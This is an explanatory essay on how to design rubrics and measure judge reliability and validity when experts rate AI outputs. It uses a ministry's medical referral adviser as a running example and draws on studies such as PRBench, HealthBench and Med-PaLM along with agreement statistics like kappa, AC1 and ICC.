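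Suppose the ministry's first draft of its form contains the line "The referral is safe, appropriate and well explained (1 to 5)". A judge who likes the explanation but doubts that the person is being sent to the right place can't express both opinions in one score. Two judges who both choose 3 may have opposite complaints, and neither has any reason to consider whether the person can get there by bus.

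*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) sets rules that would have caught these faults. It is a collection of test questions in law and finance, each with its own rubric. Every criterion must be correct, cover a single aspect, allow a yes-or-no answer on which most readers would agree, and contain all the information a judge needs. No two criteria may penalise the same mistake.

By these rules, the ministry might write: "The family can reach the named facility within two hours of leaving the clinic. Yes, no or cannot tell; give your reason." Travel times, the bus timetable and the usual fares would appear beside the question, so a judge from the capital could answer it as well as a local nurse. Clinicians would have to choose and justify the two-hour limit. A separate criterion would cover whether the facility can give the child oxygen on arrival. The adviser's recommendation of the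 regional hospital fails the travel criterion, but a recommendation of the smaller hospital forty minutes away would pass.

A criterion this precise leaves the judge little to do, and software with access to the timetable could perhaps apply it. Most of the judgement went into deciding that travel time mattered and setting the limit.

Even careful authors break such rules. One of PRBench's published finance criteria gives ten points only if the response states all four steps on a list, so a response with three steps earns the same as one with none.

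### Rubrics from Med-PaLM to PRBench

Google's work on Med-PaLM, a medical language model, produced an early and influential rubric. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, used interviews and focus groups with clinicians in three countries to choose what to rate in each answer. Clinicians judged whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, showed correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning, contained incorrect content, omitted something important, could cause harm, or was inapplicable to some group of patients. Lay raters judged whether it addressed the question's intent and was helpful.

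Rating answers on separate criteria revealed a trade-off that a single score could have hidden. Med-PaLM omitted important information in 15.3% of answers, compared with 47.6% for the model it was built on, but included inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7%, up from 16.1%. The researchers suggested that it had learned to write longer answers, which left more room for errors. The choice of judges also mattered. Clinicians found that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians, while lay raters found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 91.1% of the clinicians'.

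The QUEST framework (Tam and colleagues, 2024) gives evaluators a broader set of qualities to choose from. It groups the qualities rated in 142 studies into 17 dimensions under five principles.

| Principle | Dimensions | Something a judge might assess |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement, usefulness | Whether all the suggested diagnoses are plausible |
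| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding, reasoning | Whether the answer contains correct reasoning steps |
| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy | Whether the justification is clear and straightforward |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, self-awareness (recognition of limits), fabrication or plagiarism | Whether the answer contains potentially harmful information |
| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction | How satisfied the user is, from 1 to 10 |

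Evaluators pick the dimensions that suit their task. The list of dimensions helps them avoid overlooking something, but it reflects what researchers have chosen to rate, and a popular dimension is not necessarily informative. Trust is the most doubtful dimension because people may place a lot of trust in a fluent wrong answer.

HealthBench (2025) replaced general dimensions with criteria specific to each case, with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists the five rating categories as communication quality, instruction-following, accuracy, contextual understanding and completeness.

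Physicians wrote the conversations for its successor, based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work. Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* says that three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated the rubrics over three phases. This makes each criterion more trustworthy, but the experiment with inserted errors showed how much lists of criteria still miss. OpenAI also selected the cases partly for their difficulty, so a score on them does not estimate performance in ordinary clinical work.

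PRBench applies the same approach to law and finance. Its 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion has a weight, from −10 for a severe error to +10 for something essential. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets. The response's score is the total weight of those criteria divided by the sum of all the positive weights.

Suppose the ministry gave the referral adviser 10 points for sending the child to hospital today, 10 for naming a reachable hospital and 5 for stating the danger signs, and deducted 8 for recommending a medicine the clinic does not stock. An output that states the danger signs but sends the child to the regional hospital, which the family cannot reach that night, scores 15 out of 25, or 0.6. If it also recommends the missing medicine, the score drops to 0.28. A score of 0.6 looks like partial success, though the child would get no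 hospital care that night. A weighted sum lets lesser merits offset a fatal fault, so the ministry might instead require every output to name a reachable hospital.

Akyürek and colleagues had the criteria checked by other experts, who considered 93.9% of them justified. This supports the criteria on the list, but the check did not cover what the list had left out.

### Training the judges and hiding the source

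Judges need practice with the rubric before their ratings count. In one of QUEST's worked examples, evaluators get two hours of training and rate ten outputs, then discuss their differences while the organisers revise the guidelines. Menon and colleagues planned ten simulated cases for the same purpose. Singhal and colleagues had three clinicians rate 25 answers from each set of questions, and rewrote the instructions until the clinicians approached the task in similar ways. Practice cases should stay out of the final results, because the judges have already discussed them.

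Judges should also not know whether a person or a machine wrote an answer, or which machine, in case they favour or distrust the source. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, only 41 (29%) reported that the judges were blinded in this way, 20 used unblinded judges, and 80 did not report either way. If the ministry has only one system to test, it can mix the adviser's outputs with referral plans written by doctors.

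An evaluator who knows AI writing well may recognise it by its style, even without labels. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), three evaluators compared unlabelled pairs of real and AI-generated responses from legal proceedings for plausibility. One of them was leading the adoption of AI at a law firm and knew the typical features of machine-written legal text much better than the other two, who were practising attorneys.

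Evaluators can test whether judges recognize AI output by asking them to guess which output is AI-generated. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) asked 32 experienced clinicians to each compare five pairs of case reports on rare diseases. Each pair had one published report and one AI-generated report, and the clinicians said which they preferred and which they thought an AI had written. The paper counts clinicians who identified at most three of the five correctly as unable to tell the reports apart consistently, and most of the clinicians met that standard. The standard is lenient, because if every clinician could spot the AI's report 65% of the time, about 57% of them would still meet it. The share of correct guesses across all 160 pairs would be a better test.

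Blinding is wrong for some questions. To learn whether nurses rely too readily on a computer's advice, the ministry has to tell them the advice comes from a computer.

### Independent ratings, adjudication and reporting

Each judge should record a rating and a reason before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise the panel may adopt the opinion of its most senior member. In the Rwandan protocol, the three doctors on a panel first review a case separately. The researchers average the doctors' scale ratings, but the doctors discuss open questions, such as the most likely diagnosis, until they agree.

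The same doctors judge each referral twice, once from the consultation alone and once knowing the patient's condition five or fourteen days later. This separates sensible decisions that had bad outcomes from poor decisions that happened to turn out well.

Tam and colleagues suggest that judges discuss their differences, revise the guidelines and rate again until they reach a set level of agreement. This can clarify a badly worded criterion, but it can also lead a judge who was right to give in. Agreement reached after several rounds of discussion also doesn't show how the judges would have rated independently, so evaluators should keep the first ratings and publish them with the final ones. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that only one clinician rated each answer in their main evaluation, which left no disagreements to resolve.

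A useful report gives the full rubric and explains how the evaluators chose and excluded cases, who the judges were, who employed them, what training they had, and what they knew about the source of each answer. It should also avoid combining results that aren't comparable. In *Reading Between The Lines*, one practising attorney judged 50 items, and a second judged 49 after the researchers had revised the AI's responses. The paper therefore reports each attorney's results separately, since a single preference rate would have mixed two versions of the system.

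## How can evaluators show that their ratings measure anything?

Suppose the ministry's panel has rated the referral adviser's outputs independently and without knowing which plans came from a computer. These precautions make good ratings more likely but don't show that the ratings are good. The ministry still has to check whether a second panel would have given similar scores (reliability) and whether the outputs with high scores are safer to follow (validity). According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, evaluations of language models seldom demonstrate reliability or validity, and many omit statistics on agreement or report them without interpreting them.

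### Two doctors and 100 referral answers

Two doctors each judge 100 of the adviser's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the answers, but because each doctor accepts 90 of the 100, they would often agree even without reading them. If each accepted 90% of answers at random, both would accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by chance.

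Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two doctors, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Now suppose the doctors judge a different 100 answers, half of them bad. Both accept 45, both reject 45, and they again disagree on 10. Agreement is still 90%, but each doctor now accepts half the answers, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa rises to 0.80.

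| | Mostly good answers | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| Doctors split | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| If one doctor rejects an answer, how often the other does too | 50% | 90% |

The difference matters because the ministry hired the doctors mainly to spot bad advice. In the first set, each doctor rejected ten answers, but they agreed on only five, so when one doctor rejected an answer, the other also rejected it only half the time (last row). A hundred answers are also too few to estimate kappa precisely when rejections are rare. The 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.75.

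### The dispute over Gwet's AC1

Many researchers regard the low kappa in the first set as a fault in the statistic, and call it the kappa paradox. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of answers the judges accept. In the first set, chance agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88. Gwet reasons that judges guess on some cases and are certain about the rest, so luck explains less of their agreement than Cohen supposed. Gwet also treats a lopsided split between acceptances and rejections as a sign that judges rarely guess.

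Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, point out that 2 × p × (1 − p) is the rate at which two independent judges would *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more one-sided, even if agreement stays the same. In their extreme case, applied to the referral adviser, two doctors each reject ten of 100 answers, with none in common. Agreement is 80%, the lowest possible when both accept 90%. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, even though the doctors disagree about every answer that either of them rejected.

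Kappa and AC1, two measures of agreement, can give very different results for the same ratings. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. The researchers concluded that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. But one evaluator had classified all 57 trials as "individual", while the others found four and six community trials. The low kappa correctly indicated that the evaluators did not share a way of recognising community trials. When the evaluators classified the trials by design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues suspected that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs.

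Researchers often translate kappa into labels that run from "slight" to "almost perfect", and switching to another agreement statistic can change the label. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one rater agreed with a senior colleague on 91% of 1,170 decisions. Kappa was 0.63 ("substantial") and AC1 was 0.89 ("almost perfect"). Vach and Gerke object to applying these labels to AC1, since they were devised for kappa.

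Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, asked three rheumatologists to rate an AI system's treatment advice in ten cases. The researchers described agreement on safety as "almost perfect", with an AC1 of 0.96. But the doctors found the advice acceptably safe in 29 of their 30 ratings, and one objection can't show whether they would recognise the same dangers. On factual consistency, where they objected more often, their AC1 was −0.19.

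Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the counts, as in the first three rows of the table, so that readers can calculate either statistic. They can also test their judges on a set with many bad answers. The ministry would still need a random sample to estimate how often the adviser gives bad advice, because the ministry itself chose the proportion of bad answers in the test set.

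Readers also need to know whose agreement a figure describes. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, reports a kappa of 0.78 for an audit of flattery in chatbots. That figure measures agreement between an AI judge and the consensus of five human raters. The raters agreed much less with one another, and they included the author and three family members.

### Scales and larger panels

Cohen's kappa in its basic form handles two judges and treats all disagreements equally. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges, allows for missing ratings and can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. It compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected if the scores were unrelated to the outputs. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

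The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. The rest comes from differences between judges and from random error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish a version for consistency from one for absolute agreement. Suppose one doctor scores three answers 5, 4 and 3, and another scores them 4, 3 and 2. The consistency ICC is 1 because the doctors' scores differ by the same amount on every answer, but the absolute-agreement ICC is only 0.67 because the second doctor is a point stricter. If the ministry wants to know which of two advisers is better, and the same doctors rate both, the strictness largely cancels out. If it has set a pass mark of 4, whether an adviser passes may depend on which doctor does the rating.

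Such differences in strictness can be large. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated 20 discharge letters written by hospital doctors. The physicians received written instructions but no joint training. Their average scores for the same letters ranged from 74.8% to 87.3%. With a pass mark of 80%, the average letter would have passed with two of the physicians and failed with three.

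For language and clarity, Bentheim and colleagues found an alpha of 0.02 but an AC2 (a version of AC1 for ordered scales) of 0.88. The physicians had given nearly every letter a high score. A hospital could reasonably conclude from these scores that its letters are generally well written, but couldn't use them to find out which doctors need help with writing.

Evaluators should report a panel's low agreement alongside its favourable verdict. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* is a 2026 study of advice on pregnancy and rheumatic disease. The experts' agreement on safety, measured with a version of kappa for several judges, was between −0.03 and 0.05 for three of the models. Uniformly high scores can produce such figures, so the advice may well have been safe, but the ratings give little basis for deciding which answers were less safe.

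### What more judges buy

When judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If R is the reliability of one judge, the average of k judges has a reliability of

k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

Suppose one judge's reliability is 0.30. Ten judges give 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, while nine fall just short of 0.80.

| Judges per output | One judge's reliability is 0.30 | One judge's reliability is 0.50 | One judge's reliability is 0.70 |
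|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Each extra judge adds less reliability than the one before. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found the same pattern in essay marking, where the second marker brought the largest gain. The table also shows the value of better questions. If a clearer rubric raises one judge's reliability from 0.30 to 0.70, two judges using it are about as reliable as ten using the old one.

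Some evaluators use the formula to decide how many raters to use. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI-made drawings, took its target from an earlier collection of human ratings, in which one rater had a reliability of 0.39 and eight together had 0.84. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, sensibly suggests starting with 12 raters and then calculating how many more to recruit. However, its worked example mistakenly says that if 12 raters reach a reliability of 0.60, 20 will reach 0.80. By the formula, 20 would reach only about 0.71, and reaching 0.80 would take 32.

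A reported ICC means little unless readers know whether it describes one judge or the average of many, because averaging raises reliability so much. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of the same six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. Guidelines from Koo and Li, set out in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, classify an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one above 0.9 as excellent, so the reliability of these ratings is poor or excellent depending on which ICC is used. Koo and Li therefore ask researchers to state which version they used. A hospital that will have one doctor check each output should look at the ICC for a single rater.

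The Spearman–Brown formula depends on assumptions that evaluators can easily overlook. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, explains that it holds if the added raters are essentially parallel, meaning they measure the same thing about equally well, though it can also hold in some other circumstances. *How many days are needed?*, a study of activity trackers, states that one measurement's error must be unrelated to another's. Suppose ten doctors from the capital all assume that the clinic has an ambulance. All ten will accept the distant regional hospital, and their shared mistake will affect a reliability statistic as if it were a real merit of the answer. An eleventh doctor from the capital won't help, but someone who arranges transport might. The formula also treats every difference between judges as error, although qualified people sometimes disagree for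 good reasons.

How reliable the ratings need to be depends on their purpose. Ellis finds no convincing basis for a fixed threshold when the aim is to compare the averages of two groups, though many researchers insist on a reliability of at least 0.70 or 0.80. More cases can make up for noisy measurement. In one of Ellis's calculations, a study that needs 42 participants with a perfect measure needs 388 with a reliability of 0.10. Ellis reasons that the most efficient reliability is one minus the share of the budget spent on measurement. Doctors' time is likely to take up most of the ministry's budget, and the adviser can produce another answer for almost nothing, so the ministry should compare two advisers by having a few doctors rate many answers. This argument does not cover decisions about a single output, which require a dependable individual rating.

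### What a clean sample cannot rule out

Suppose the panel reads 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds no serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the panel can therefore rule out rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. If nurses consult the adviser 50,000 times a year, a 2% rate would mean 1,000 seriously harmful recommendations.

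When no outputs are harmful, dividing three by the number of outputs approximates the upper limit on the true rate of harm. The limit is about 1% for 300 outputs and 0.1% for 3,000. This shortcut is less accurate for very small samples. For ten outputs, the number of cases in the arthritis study, it gives 30%, but the actual limit is about 26%.

These limits also assume that the judges notice every harmful output. If they notice only half, finding no harm in 100 outputs is compatible with a rate of about 6%. Having more people read each output catches more harm, but the same number of readings then covers fewer outputs. Suppose the ministry can pay for 1,000 readings, and each doctor independently notices a given danger half the time. Ten doctors reading the same 100 outputs would miss almost nothing, but if they found no dangers, the limit would still be 3%. Two doctors reading each of 500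 outputs would catch three-quarters of the dangers, and if they found none, the limit would be about 0.8%. One doctor per output would lower it to 0.6%, but the ministry could not measure agreement between doctors.

### Four kinds of evidence for validity

Low reliability limits validity. The correlation between ratings and any other measure can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, so the ceiling is 0.89 for a reliability of 0.80 and 0.55 for a reliability of 0.30. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that judges may consistently prefer longer answers even where length has nothing to do with correctness. The ministry therefore needs other evidence of validity, which it could look for in four places.

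The ministry could check whether its form covers the whole construct, which psychologists call content validity. Rural nurses, parents and transport organisers could read the form and name anything else that would stop a child from reaching suitable care. This check relies on opinion, but it is cheap, and the ministry can fix a gap found at this stage by adding one question.

The ratings should also agree with related measures. If triage experts have independently written plans for the same referrals, outputs that resemble those plans should usually score higher.

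Judges using the form should score good outputs higher than bad ones. To check this, the ministry could take sound referral plans, insert a wrong dose or a closed hospital into half of them, and see whether the judges score the damaged plans lower. Farrow and colleagues tested automated rubric scores in this way, with poor results, and evaluators should test human judges too. The inserted errors should be subtle ones that the adviser might really make, because judges can tell a sensible plan from nonsense with any form.

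Evidence that ratings predict real outcomes is usually the most convincing and the hardest to get. If the ratings measure safe referral, then among children with similarly urgent conditions, those whose families followed highly rated advice should reach suitable care more often than those whose families followed poorly rated advice.

### A validated instrument for AI summaries

Hospitals use language models to condense a patient's notes into one summary. A clinician who reads only the summary can't see what is missing, so the hospital needs another way to judge the summary's quality. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a form for rating these summaries, the PDSQI-9, and reports more thorough testing of it than most evaluators do of their own forms.

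The researchers adapted an older form for rating notes that clinicians write. They chose and worded the items in a three-round "semi-Delphi" process, in which experts comment on a draft and the organisers revise it between rounds. The nine items cover whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, and whether it draws the information together, cites the notes it relies on, or uses stigmatising language.

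Seven physicians then evaluated 779 summaries that several language models had produced from real patient records. The headline reliability, an ICC of 0.867 for the average of five physicians' ratings, is good by Koo and Li's guidelines. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.57 for one physician, which is only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which describes individual ratings, was almost the same at 0.575. For the item on accuracy, which probably matters most to a patient's safety, alpha was 0.394. A hospital that uses the same form but assigns one physician to each summary should expect lower reliability than the headline figure.

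The evidence for validity is mixed. The experts' work on the items is evidence that the form covers what it should. Summaries of longer notes scored slightly lower for succinctness and organisation, as expected, but the correlations were weak (about −0.2). The form also separated good summaries from bad ones. The researchers call this discriminant validity, though the term more often refers to telling one construct from another. They had made the summaries bad on purpose, so the result doesn't show that physicians using the form would notice one missing allergy in an otherwise excellent summary.

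Scores on the nine items also tended to rise and fall together, with a Cronbach's alpha (a different statistic from Krippendorff's) of 0.879. Researchers often cite such figures as a sign that a form measures a single quality. Ellis warns against this because alpha also rises as a form gets longer. In Ellis's example, a test of two unrelated qualities has an alpha of 0.35 with four items and 0.80 with twenty. Alpha might also be high if a physician who likes a summary gives it good marks for everything.

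The study did not follow patients, so the scores do not show that clinicians who read the better summaries make fewer mistakes. A hospital could still reasonably use the form, with several physicians rating each summary, to reject a model that writes poor summaries. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes how the form's developers have since used it to build AI judges, so any weakness in the physicians' ratings may carry over to those judges.

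### Checking ratings against outcomes

Evaluators of AI advice have rarely checked whether their ratings predict what happens to people. The nearest medical evidence concerns discharge letters that doctors wrote. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* cites earlier research in which patients with clearer, more complete and more accurate letters had fewer complications after leaving hospital. This gives some support to forms that rate those qualities. However, patients with simple illnesses are easier to write about and less likely to have complications, so the better letters may not have been the reason.

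Forecasting offers a stricter test because forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used forecasting tournaments in which people explained their predictions and others rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Agreement among raters was low, with an average kappa of 0.24 across 850 pairs of raters who had each judged at least 100 explanations in common. Merging the five scores into two categories lowered it to 0.12. The features of explanations that went with high ratings also did not match those that went with accurate forecasts, so raters were giving some features too much or too little weight as signs of accuracy. An AI system's explanation of a referral is a different kind of text, but this result is a reason to doubt that an explanation a panel rates highly comes with better advice.

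Employers could run such checks too, since they can observe the people they hire. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants* compared schools' ratings of applicants for teaching posts with estimates of the teachers' "value added", meaning their effect on pupils' results. A weak correlation can come from either noisy or irrelevant ratings, so the paper also calculated how the correlation would change if two or three people rated each applicant. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants could do the same with its reviewers' ratings, though it could not observe how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

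Follow-up in the Kenyan audit of AI Consult found no patient who came to harm, so the audit can't show that the physicians' ratings of harm predict harm. The physicians who flagged harmful advice may still have been right, because clinicians had not acted on some of that advice, many dangerous recommendations do no damage on a given day, and the follow-up may have missed some harm.

The ministry would have the same problem if it compared its panel's ratings with the times at which children reached hospital. Nurses who know the district will override some of the worst advice, and those children may arrive as quickly as any others. The panel's low ratings would then seem unrelated to arrival times, even if every one of them was right. The clinics would therefore need to record what the adviser recommended, whether the nurse followed it, and when the child arrived.

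## What should be done when qualified judges disagree?

Suppose the adviser tells a nurse to treat a six-year-old with an asthma attack at the clinic and check again in an hour, instead of sending the child to hospital. Two experienced doctors on the ministry's panel rate this advice for safety from 1 to 5. One gives it a 5, because inhaled medicine usually works and a night journey is also risky. The other gives it a 1, because the child could get worse and die. The average is 3. Another output, which both doctors consider mediocre but harmless, gets two 3s and so has the same average. If the ministry passes every output that averages at least 3, both pass, and someone who reads only the averages won't know that one doctor considered the first output unsafe.

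The right response depends on why the doctors disagree. The doctor who gave the score of 1 may score everything strictly, may know something about the clinic that the other doesn't, or may accept less risk.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein imagine two judges who each sentence the same ten offenders. If Judge A's sentences are longer on average, the difference is level noise. Pattern noise occurs when the judges also rank the offenders differently, for instance because Judge B is less lenient when the victim was vulnerable. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who may decide differently when tired or in a hurry. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly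 chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

Level noise is the easiest to correct, because the ministry can see that one doctor scores everything a point lower and adjust for it. Occasion noise can be large, but it only shows up if judges rate some outputs twice. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which surgeons answered questions about the same 19 test cases on two occasions. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed.

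### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts agree when safety is at stake. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four language models from 2025 or earlier produced 360 answers. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

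| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | Krippendorff's alpha | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | −0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
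| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability, measured by the ICC, was poor on every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Alpha was negative for four factors, but only the value for boundaries was clearly below zero. Jafari and colleagues interpret a negative alpha as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. The result for boundaries doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders, since the ICC for boundaries was slightly positive. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Two scores for the same answer therefore usually differed more than two scores picked at random from all the scores, because the random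 pairs sometimes both came from C and matched. This pushed alpha below zero.

The paper reports the greatest disagreement on suicide and self-harm. On a five-point scale, scores for answers about suicidal thoughts deviated by an average of 0.60 of a point, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). That gap is small, and the deviation for answers about hallucinations was slightly larger than for those about suicide. Still, agreement was no better on cases where a mistake could be fatal, which is where an institution most needs it.

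### The outlooks behind the scores

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the ratings. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided direct harm even if they offered little therapeutic help. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe answer could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. C stressed culture and circumstances. An AI system can't determine how isolated its user is or whom that person could turn to, so C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A rated 4 for boundaries, C rated 163 a 2.

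The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists held different but defensible clinical philosophies, and that more training or discussion would not have resolved their disagreement. The interviews make that plausible, especially for boundaries. But people can also construct a philosophy afterwards to explain their scores, and the rubric may have caused part of the gap. It described a 2 as an answer that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that had no disclaimer but did not overstep fitted none of the five descriptions. A 4 required a "clear role statement", which is closer to C's standard than to A's.

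The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more if they had answered separate yes/no questions about whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it attempts a diagnosis. Whether to require the statement would still be a question of values, but the organisation could decide it once instead of leaving each psychiatrist to decide it 360 times.

The harm scores are harder to interpret because the paper's rubric and text conflict. In the printed rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean C saw the least harm of the three judges. According to the text, those scores mean C saw the most. If the rubric is right, C was strict about boundaries and empathy but lenient about harm.

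### 186 physicians and yes/no criteria

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion about individual judges. It analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians who had helped to check OpenAI's health benchmark. In each of 29,511 cases, physicians, usually only two, decided whether one answer met one criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

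Borgohain and Mariathas then calculated where the variation in the verdicts came from. Only 2.4% came from some physicians saying "met" more often than others, and 15.8% came from answers meeting some criteria more often than others. Neither difference explained the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

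The paper overstates the noise by treating all of the 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise. Its statistical model had no separate term for the case, so that share also includes real differences between good and bad answers. Pairs of physicians gave different verdicts about 22% of the time, and half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance that comes from disagreement. The total variance was 0.18, so by this rough calculation disagreement accounts for about 60% of it. A little over 20% of the total must then reflect differences between answers that the physicians agreed on, and strictness still explains very little.

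Missing information explains somewhat more of the disagreement. A separate group process had already labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, a 2.55-fold difference in the odds. When the only uncertainty was medical, because the evidence itself was unclear, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, about the same as with no uncertainty. This may be because physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing facts would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

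### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. The psychiatrists' ICC of 0.09 to 0.30 is the share of variation due to the answers, where higher is better, while the physicians' 2.4% is the share due to the judges, where lower is better. Borgohain and Mariathas make this mistake when they compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 for agreement between clinicians in another study.

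The psychiatrists' averages show that they differed systematically, and the small number of judges is one likely reason. Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different specialties and theoretical orientations, and on a panel of that size one psychiatrist with an unusual outlook gives a third of the scores. The panel can show that large differences exist, but it is too small to show how common they are.

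The form of the question probably affects agreement too. A yes/no criterion leaves judges less room to apply their own standards than a scale for "empathy" does. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used a 30-item form to assess 90 simulated conversations, most of them involving some suicide risk. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. This may have been raised by the fact that the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and by the feedback they got on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Even so, the result shows that experts can agree when judging how chatbots handle suicide risk.

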